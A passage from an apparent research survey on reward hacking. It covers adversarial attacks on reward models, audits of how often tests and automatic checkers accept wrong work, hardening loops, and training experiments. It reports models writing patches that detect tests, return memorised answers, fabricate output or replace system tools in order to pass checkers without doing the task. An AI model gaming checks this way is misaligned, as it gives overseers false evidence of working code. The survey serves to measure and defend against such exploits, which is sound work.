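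In a test that used a gold model as the true reward, Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of prompts by a strict criterion. The success rate fell to 16% when the terms of its objective were weighted equally, and to zero when the threshold was removed.

By the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target reward model scores one response higher and a trusted gold model scores the other higher. This can happen by chance when the two responses are similar. The strict criterion therefore requires the adversarial response to score above average on the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. If gold scores are normally distributed, that puts it among the worst 2.5% of ordinary responses.

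Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and asked people and two language models to judge the results. They compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, and with ordinary reinforcement learning run for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy.

| Target | TextFooler, judged by people | Extended training, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
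|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the target. People judged the attack on Llama-Nemotron successful 83% of the time, but the rate was 24% when Llama 405B was the judge. Bukharin and colleagues warn that these attacks can also fool a language-model judge, which would make the reported success rate too low. The human figures are less precise, with standard errors of about 5 percentage points, because people judged only about 50 responses for each method.

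Each targeted reward model had a different weakness. Skywork could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks developed against one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so testing one reward model reveals little about the weaknesses of another.

Older text attacks rarely succeed against reward models because they were designed to change a classifier's label while leaving the meaning of the text almost the same. An attack on a reward model has to raise the score of a response that is worse than another one, and replacing words with synonyms seldom makes a response much worse. In the gold-model test, TextFooler met the standard criterion on 19% of new prompts but never met the strict one. StyleAdv, which rewrites text in another style, met neither.

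Like ensembles, Adv-RM misses errors that its reward models share. Low disagreement was also uninformative about quality in the gold-model test. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, compared with −0.70 among the attacker's responses.

REFORM also uses the target reward model to guide its search, steering a language model one token at a time towards responses that the target will score wrongly. It found good responses with falsely low scores more reliably than random edits or prompts based on known biases. Both REFORM and the simpler methods found bad responses with falsely high scores, which matter more for gaming.

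### Nonsense that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search only for text that is plainly worthless, so they don't have to judge its quality. They scramble the attacker's output before the reward model sees it, then train the attacker on the resulting scores. The attack needs no second reward model and no access to the target model's weights. It succeeds if the scrambled text scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

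One target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. One version of the attack produced text that averaged 33.6 and beat GPT-5's answer in 97.6% of cases. Another averaged 43.8 and beat it in every case. Against a similar model based on Qwen, the two versions succeeded in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases, respectively.

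Most gibberish does not fool a reward model. Random text averaged −3.4 on the Llama-based model and never outscored GPT-5. In the version that reached 100% success, scrambled text succeeded only 1.1% of the time before the attacker was trained. The search found rare patterns that a sample of random text would almost certainly miss, much as random noise misses the small changes that fool an image classifier.

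### Model size and search budget

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attackers and budgets differ. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran the same attacks on reward models and on search-engine models that rank passages by relevance. For reward models, they edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one or the search reached 512 steps. Each step tried 256 candidate edits and kept the best 16 versions.

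The comparison used 100 prompts on which every reward model initially ranked the responses correctly. The table shows the attack success rates for three sizes of a Skywork model, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Parameters | Random character and word edits | Swaps guided by the reward model's gradient | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
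| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to fool, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted any rise in score as a failure. The smallest model failed in 0.46% of cases and the largest in 2.01%.

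The swaps suggested by a language model succeeded most often, but some of those successes may not be errors by the reward model. In one published example, the edited version of a harmful guide includes a warning that such content is illegal, so a higher score may be partly deserved. Tamber and colleagues assume that a rejected response remains worse than the preferred one after any edits, but this becomes less certain as the number of edits grows.

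The effect of the search budget was tested on models that retrieve passages for a search engine. The larger budget allowed 16 times as many candidate edits in total as the smaller one.

| Model | Success with the smaller budget | Success with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Hardened against these edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The results with the larger budget show that hardening mostly increased the number of steps the attack needed. With the smaller budget alone, hardening would appear to have nearly solved the problem. Reward models may respond differently, but these results are a good reason to report the number of steps an attack needs as well as its success rate.

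### A radius for the direction of an update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a certificate for a reward model. It concerns a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model gives the advantage the wrong sign, training makes a response more likely when it should make it less likely, or the reverse.

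Most reward models turn a response into a long list of numbers h, called features, and then calculate the reward as a weighted sum, w·h + b. Let h̄ be the average of the features over the group. The constant b cancels out, so the advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄)

If the weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δ·(h − h̄), which can be no larger than ‖δ‖ · ‖h − h̄‖. The sign therefore stays the same for any change in the weights smaller than

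Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but one is a distance of 2 from the average features and the other a distance of 12. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05, so changing the weights by 0.1 could reverse the update for the second response but not for the first. The reward model's judgement of the unusual response is therefore more fragile, even though the advantages are equal.

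The radius covers only changes to the final weights w, with the rest of the network fixed. Like the certified radius in vision, it guarantees that a decision is stable but not that it is correct. It also grows in proportion to the scale of the reward, so comparing reward models fairly would require dividing Δ by ‖w‖.

Ono and colleagues tested whether the radius also tracks robustness to broader changes. They altered all the parameters of a summarisation reward model and, separately, added noise to its inputs. The rank correlation between a response's radius and how often its sign stayed the same was 0.72 for parameter changes and 0.67 for input noise. Responses with a larger radius also more often had the same sign under a gold model, which is evidence that fragile judgements are more likely to be wrong.

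They then used the radius in training by multiplying each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how large a change in the weights to guard against. With ε = 0.1, the first response in the example keeps two-thirds of its advantage, and the update for the second reverses direction. The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to human-written ones.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Training with the radius |
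|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method helped most where ordinary training did badly and made almost no difference where ordinary training already worked. It did not prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

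A developer could calculate the radii before training, using responses from the starting policy. But this would miss exploits that the policy has not yet written, and nobody has tested whether a reward model with larger radii is harder to game.

### Would training find the same failures?

An attacker may find failures that ordinary training would not reach, and this objection is strongest for nonsense text. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the attacker's output and used no KL penalty, whereas a policy in ordinary training starts out producing readable text and is usually penalized for moving far from it.

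If the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token nonsense text a probability of 1 in 1,000, writing that text just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 141 from that policy. Selecting the best of 60,000 responses requires only 10. There may also be no gradual route to such text, because a policy that drifted part of the way would lose reward. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7, well below GPT-5's average of 17.5, and the score rose above 30 only when all 2,048 tokens were included.

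Tamber and colleagues also show that a reward model can be easy to attack and still be useful. All three kinds of edit succeeded against their standard 3-billion-parameter reward model in at least 93% of attacks. They used an 8-billion-parameter version, made with the same method, to train a policy with a KL penalty. A language-model judge preferred the trained policy's responses in 55.5% of comparisons and the starting model's in 39.2%.

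However, ordinary training does reach some serious failures. A policy trained on the step-by-step graders in *Reward Under Attack* earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. Some weaknesses that Adv-RM found also seem easy to reach, since a language model can readily repeat a prompt or leave out punctuation.

Hardening experiments test more directly whether the failures that attacks find matter in ordinary training, since correcting irrelevant failures should make little difference. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's responses to the reward model's training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, then repeated the process once. Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the standard one.

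Better accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because the reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Extra data alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because another method that adds responses from unrelated prompts produced less stable training. The corrections evidently generalised from the attacker's responses to some of the failures that ordinary policies find.

The benefit was mainly protection against overoptimisation, since the best policy in the gold-model test improved only slightly. Adding many more than 1,000 attack responses made the final policy worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar to one another. The whole process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

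Other hardening experiments found smaller gains. Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of adversarial training. A judge preferred the resulting policy in 46.3% of comparisons and a policy trained on the standard reward model in 42.6%, with the rest ties. Under a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies trained on the hardened reward model also stayed closer to the starting model. Policies that Wu and colleagues trained with the paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of comparisons. Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM kept the quality of the trained policies about the same and made their responses slightly less harmful.

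Hardening a reward model also protects it best against the kinds of attack it was trained on. Tamber and colleagues found that training against character edits and word swaps did not reliably protect their models against inserted sentences. A fair test of a hardened reward model therefore needs attacks that were not used in its training.

Attack results would be more informative if researchers also reported how likely the starting policy is to write each bad response. Kwa and colleagues estimated this for the texts they found. The degree of overoptimisation γ refers to a stated number of samples from the starting policy, but an attack success rate alone does not show how far training would have to move the policy to produce the bad responses. Researchers can compute the probability of any response directly from the language model, so reporting it takes little extra work. A low probability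 is only partly reassuring, because training can raise it if each step along the way earns more reward.

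## How often do tests and automatic checkers accept wrong work?

A verifier either accepts a piece of work or rejects it, so it has no score to inflate gradually, as a reward model does. Its typical fault is the false positive, wrong work that earns full reward. Researchers count false positives in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same checker:

false-positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

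wrong share of passes = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

hackable share = tasks on which someone found wrong work that passes / all tasks

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a strong model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the checker also accepts 5 wrong answers, which make up 9% of the passes. If a weak model answers only 10 correctly, the checker accepts 9 wrong answers, or 47% of the passes. The share of tasks counted as hackable depends on how hard someone has searched for wrong answers that pass, because one is enough to count a task.

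### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs and looking for failures. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. Ray starts with simple tasks that have known answers and alters the answers using a list of typical mistakes, such as giving two contradictory results. Each altered answer is labeled right or wrong based on how it was altered. A loose checker and a strict one then grade the same answers. Ray reports the false-positive rate, how often the two checkers disagree, and how often the loose one accepts an answer that the strict one rejects.

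The experiments covered arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured messages with which a model operates another program) and short Python programs.

| Work checked | False positives, loose checker | False positives, strict checker | Most effective additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | 0% | Requiring a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% | Checking the values passed to the tool |
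| Programs | 55.7% | 0% | Ignoring printed text, adding hidden tests |

These rates are weak evidence of how often checkers in general use accept wrong work, because Ray deliberately put bugs in the loose checkers and the strict checkers fix each one. The method is more useful for diagnosis, since every disagreement between a loose and a strict checker points to a missing check.

Ray also measured how many queries a search needs to find an exploit when it sees only the reward. The search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. Random draws would do about as well if 76% of the arithmetic templates and 86% of the tool-call templates were exploits, so the result mostly reflects how many exploits the pool contains. A language model that rarely writes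 such answers would need many more attempts.

A replay on open-source checkers gives a better idea of real software.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Answers it could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none in the set | 0 of 80 |

All ten false positives contained the right value, but not in the final-answer format that the strict checker requires. A developer who accepts a looser format might count them as correct. The perfect score for jsonschema is uninformative because jsonschema could not parse any of the tool calls.

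Ray warns that a checker can lower its false-positive rate by accepting a narrower range of answers, and recommends reporting the acceptance and parsing rates alongside it. In this replay, the SymPy checker did not lose any correct answers, and its acceptance rate fell from 50% to 40% only because it rejected the ten wrong ones. But more answers failed to parse, so it might reject correct work in other formats.

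Rajan used a similar method on real graders for scientific tasks. He corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise, and ran the 780 results through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, including one that checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. Language-model attackers had not broken any of these five, probably because they look for shortcuts, while corrupted outputs reveal loose tolerances and fields the grader never checks.

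### Checking exploits against the reference fix

Wrong work is harder to label reliably in software repair, where a problem can have many valid solutions. Rajan's main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a description of a problem in a real program, tests that a repair must pass, and a reference fix written by the program's developers. An exploit is a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, and a task is hackable if it has at least one exploit.

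The first attacker was Claude Sonnet 4. It received the problem description, the tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a label saying that the exploit must not be this fix. It could propose three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed high confidence.

Rajan then compared every passing patch with the reference fix. He first removed patches whose changed lines matched the fix's, ignoring spacing and comments. For each task with patches left, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program twice on the reference fix and discarded any input whose result changed between runs. He then ran it once on each patch, and counted a patch as an exploit if its result differed from the reference fix's on any remaining input.

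Sonnet 4 produced 25 passing patches on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. Excluding those three leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, did not exclude them and reported 28.6%.

| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs the description states |
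|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference lines, average of three runs | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The exploits include patches that detect the test and behave differently under it, return memorised answers, or fix only the case the tests cover.

The last row of the table is closest to training, because a policy would not see the reference fix. Counting every passing patch in that row as an exploit would have given a rate of 49% instead of 32%, because some of the patches were correct. Without the reference lines, 28 of the 91 passing patches from the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, matched the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it saw them. For a small problem, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and the attacker described some of its "exploits" as the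 true fix. It may also have remembered published fixes from its training.

The comparison can also count valid patches as wrong, because a correct solution can differ from the reference fix. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the problem description lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 8.2%. When a person read the same patches and counted only those that looked like hacks, the rate was 16.3%. The same 25 patches can therefore give rates from 8.2% to 28.6%, depending on the rule for deciding which are wrong.

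The 22.4% also comes from only 49 tasks, drawn from just two of the benchmark's 12 programs. Random variation alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 36%.

### Wrong work among ordinary passes

Rajan ran the same comparison on training data from SWE-smith, a public collection. It includes 5,016 recorded attempts that developers used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. They kept an attempt only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

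He compared 873 of these patches with their reference fixes. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the problem description mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 19.4% and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. Most of the others had harmless differences, such as the order of their output. No person labelled these cases, but a second model, which did not see the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong, so the rate is between 6.4% and 10.5%.

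The same method gave 5.4% for released training data from R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The 2.3% figure is a lower bound because some of the differing patches were not reviewed. These results show that wrong fixes entered the training data, but not that they harmed the trained models.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited passing runs by recent models on five coding benchmarks. A language-model agent lists each task's requirements and writes tests for those that a submission may violate. A new test counts against the submission only if the reference solution passes it, the submission fails it, and a second agent agrees, from the task description alone, that the task requires the tested behaviour.

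By this rule, 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only 28 passing runs on two tasks. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose designers wrote new tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

Rajan also audited passing work on DeepSWE and found only 0.9% of it wrong. The intermediate results help to explain the difference.

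| Audit of passing work on DeepSWE | Share counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: tests written for each submission | 43.5% |
| Yao and colleagues: tests found for some submissions, applied to all | 64.0% |
| Yao and colleagues: SWE-ABS, which adds tests before seeing submissions | 8.6% |
| Rajan: differs from the reference on a stated requirement | 40.3% |
| Rajan: two models also call it wrong | 3.5% |
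| Rajan: a final strict review confirms it | 0.9% |

The two audits covered different submissions, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but Rajan's figure before any review is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues found. Most of the disagreement between the audits seems to come from how they decided which differences are errors. The final review called 20 of the 47 remaining patches harmless and 15 uncertain, so 0.9% is best read as a lower bound.

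The first three rows use the same 2,848 passing runs, but their rates range from 8.6% to 64.0%. Applying each new test to every submission for the same task takes fewer resources than auditing each submission separately. But the separate audits confirmed only about half of the resulting rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

### Do leaderboard results confirm an audit?

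If weak tests help models pass, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan checked this on 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. The pass rate was higher on the hacked tasks for 130 of the 134 submissions.

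All the submissions faced the same 49 tasks, so if the hackable group happened to contain several easy ones, nearly every model would do better on it. Rajan therefore calculated the same gap for random groups of tasks. Groups matched for difficulty and for the size of the reference fix produced a gap that large at most once in 2,000 draws.

Most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. Sonnet 5.5, the attacker, had passed 32 of the 49 tasks by any means, including correct fixes, and all 28 hackable tasks were among them. The gap for those 32 tasks was 27.1 points, almost as large as for the hackable ones. The result for the random groups also changed when they contained as many passable tasks as the hackable group. They then matched its gap 9% of the time.

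Combining three attacker runs gave somewhat stronger evidence. The gap was 30.9 points for the 29 tasks that were hackable in at least two runs, and matched random groups showed a gap that large only 1.4% of the time. Weak tests seem to raise pass rates, but the effect is modest after accounting for how easy the tasks are anyway.

Such a correlation cannot validate an audit by itself, because tasks that are easy to pass produce a gap whether or not their tests accept wrong work. The first version of Rajan's audit listed 14 tasks, three of them by mistake, since their tests had accepted only correct fixes. Those 14 tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, which was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Removing the three errors reduced the gap to 7.6 points, so the less accurate audit had the stronger correlation.

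### A quality score and the difficulty of repairs

To choose which tasks to repair, Rajan combines several measurements into an environment quality score:

EQS = 0.35·V + 0.30·(1 − H) + 0.20·F₁ + 0.15·D

V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of exploits that pass. F₁ measures how closely a language-model judge agrees with the test results, and D estimates how learnable the task is for different models. Tasks scoring above 0.70 stay as they are, those from 0.40 to 0.70 go to repair, and those below 0.40 are dropped. Of 50 sampled tasks, 38 stayed, 11 needed repair and one was dropped.

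Rajan set the weights in advance instead of fitting them to training results, and uses the score only to select tasks. With these weights, a task's other qualities can make up for a serious weakness. For example, a task that accepts 90% of exploits but is otherwise perfect scores 0.73, so it would stay unchanged. Of the 11 tasks that were really hackable, only eight were among the 11 sent to repair. Only one task was dropped, so at least two hackable tasks stayed in the set without repair.

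Repairing a task means adding a test that the exploit fails and the reference fix passes. A language model wrote the candidate tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it, typically because of incorrect imports or false assumptions about what a function should return.

A language-model judge could not reliably tell whether a test blocked an exploit. It was right in 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the test on both patches. Discarding tests that rejected the reference fix raised this only to 26 of 42. In the run that did not discard those tests, the average quality score rose from 0.570 to 0.816 and the judge reported seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs.

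Repairs are much more dependable when every new test is run on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. With this rule, the pipeline produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan eventually confirmed in the SWE-smith data.

Careful manual repair does not remove every weakness either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version, given two attempts at each task, one with access to the tests and one without.

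### Attacking and repairing at scale

In the largest survey of terminal tasks, which an agent completes through a command line, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the checkers of 1,860 tasks without doing the work. They did not show the models the checkers' code. The researchers have published the survey three times, describing the same 3,632 successful attacks but counting the hackable tasks differently each time.

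| Publication | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|
| Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench* (April) | 331 |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June) | 323 |
| Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October) | 409 |

The June and October counts both include 238 hackable tasks from one source, but the number from the Terminal-Bench family was 85 in June and 171 in October. The attacks were the same, so the change seems to come from how the researchers confirmed cases and merged duplicates. The October count is 22% of the tasks.

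A language model decided which passing attempts were hacks. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no errors, though the error rate could still be as high as about 6% if those tasks were typical. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the attacks into overlapping classes. The most common, in 62% of successful attacks, was work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Fabricated output appeared in 29%, and smaller classes included reading the answers and replacing system tools.

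Zhong and colleagues developed a loop of three language-model agents to repair such checkers. A hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to block the exploit, and a solver tries to do the task honestly. The loop keeps a change only if the solver still passes, and the hacker then attacks the new version.

The solver is meant to stop the fixer from blocking honest solutions. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the researchers saved time by using one reference solution in place of the solver. The final checker blocked every attack in their test set, but it also rejected every honest solution. The reference solution did not use the standard interface that honest solutions relied on, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that interface. In one round, the fixer detected that the interface no longer worked and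 narrowed the defence, but later updates copied from other tasks undid the correction. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still blocked every attack.

Zeng and colleagues improved the loop by first moving the checker into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task asks for. The hacker may read the checker's code. Each change to the checker must pass a review, and the changed checker must accept a stock of known solutions and a new honest attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, hardened the checkers. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each.

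| Type of attempt | Original checker | After moving the checker | After 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without further help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and hardly affected honest work. Moving the checker did little to stop an attacker who could read its code, and that attacker still succeeded in most attempts at the end. A policy in training doesn't normally see the code, but it can learn about the checker from many rewarded attempts. The 12.1% may therefore understate what a policy could find during training.

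Without the three checks on each repair, attacks with access to the code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%, but the share of honest work accepted fell to 71.2%.

Although 12.1% of attempts succeeded, 17.6% of tasks were broken at least once in three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been 32%. It was lower because the successes were concentrated in a few weak tasks. Those tasks would keep rewarding exploits in training, even if the average task were secure.

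*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a scanner from the University of California, Berkeley, that looks for weaknesses in a whole benchmark. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores work. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, such as answers that the agent being tested can access or a checker that trusts output that agent can alter. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure.

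The scanner reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The number of flaws is a poor measure of gameability because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark can matter more than a hundred that each affect a single task.

Wang and colleagues then had another agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but a new scan usually found others, which retesting only the original exploits would have missed. The hackable share fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of scanning and patching brought those four below 10%, and two of them to zero. Many of the others let the agent and the checker share an environment, a flaw that requires a redesign instead of a patch.

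### What a reported rate should state

In audits of SWE-bench Verified, the rate at which tests accepted wrong work depended heavily on the attacker. BenchJack's exploit passed at least 90% of the benchmark's tasks by interfering with how the tests report their results. Sonnet 5.5 wrote exploits for 57.8% of the sampled tasks, and Sonnet 4 for 22.4%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an earlier exploit from the same Berkeley group that built BenchJack scored 73% (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*), while BenchJack's scored at least 90%.

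Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and asks auditors to name the attacker and repeat the runs. As with image classifiers, a failed attack does not show that no exploit exists. A report should therefore also give the number of attempts per task, what the attacker could see, and how the auditor decided that passing work was wrong. Alongside the rate, it should give the share of honest work that the checker accepts.

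In Rajan's main result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8% of 49 tasks on average over three runs. It was shown the tests and part of the reference fix, and was allowed three patches per task. A patch counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference fix on any of 6 to 12 inputs. The rate was 21.8% when only inputs stated in the problem description were counted.

The number of attempts matters especially for anyone planning to train on the tasks, because a training run may sample each task hundreds of times. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks in total.

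## Do scores taken before training predict gaming during training?

An audit can show that a test suite accepts wrong programs, but not what a model learns when the suite rewards them. Rajan, whose audit found many such suites, called for testing this directly by training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same amount of computation. In one 2026 experiment, a score taken before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs. In another, a simulator predicted when hacking would take over a training run. Neither predicts from the reward alone how much true performance a run will lose.

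### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this directly on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, a related project, adds about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained one arm with the original tests as the reward and the other with the extra tests. The arms were otherwise the same, with 250 problems, 400 training steps, and five runs each using matching random seeds. The main model was a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek and Llama models of similar size. Zhang preregistered the main analyses by writing down the hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data.

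Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran them against both sets of tests. A problem's leakiness is

leakiness = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones / programs that pass the original tests

If 8 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 2 of those 8 fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 25%. Zhang calculated the same ratio for the programs that earned reward during training on the original tests. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between the two ratios was 0.80, or 0.79 after accounting for difficulty. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

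| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged problems (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that were really wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The last row of the table is needed because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs. About half were correct enough, and failed the extra tests because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a time limit or a different convention. The share judged wrong fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as Zhang refined the rules.

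### Exposure without measurable damage

The weak tests barely affected how well the models solved new problems. On 292 problems that neither group had trained on, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless. The models trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weak tests mainly inflated the training score.

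The small gap is only weakly reassuring because neither arm improved much. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of Python problems, or about 2 points overall. The data cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain.

Zhang describes the audit as measuring "exposure, not final damage". The audit shows where wrong programs will be rewarded, but damage depends on whether training makes those programs more common. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and the weak tests accepted them.

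The training method helps to explain why the errors did not spread. The model writes a group of eight programs per problem, and the update reinforces all the passing ones equally. The update reinforces only wrong code when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one pass. Even then, the model did not converge on a single exploit. On the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

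The correlation of 0.80 was also easier to achieve because the models changed little between the audit and the training measurement. Both calculate the same ratio on the same problems, so the correlation partly measures how repeatable that ratio is. A harder test would use a reward that changes the policy a lot.

Zhang also trained new DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence that there was none, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. All the models were small and the problems short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. A more capable model might find ways to pass during training that it never tried before training.

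Measuring exposure is still useful for deciding which tests to repair first, because half of the false positives in the Qwen runs came from just 18 problems.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study loopholes that training does amplify. They define the onset of reward hacking as

onset = the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack

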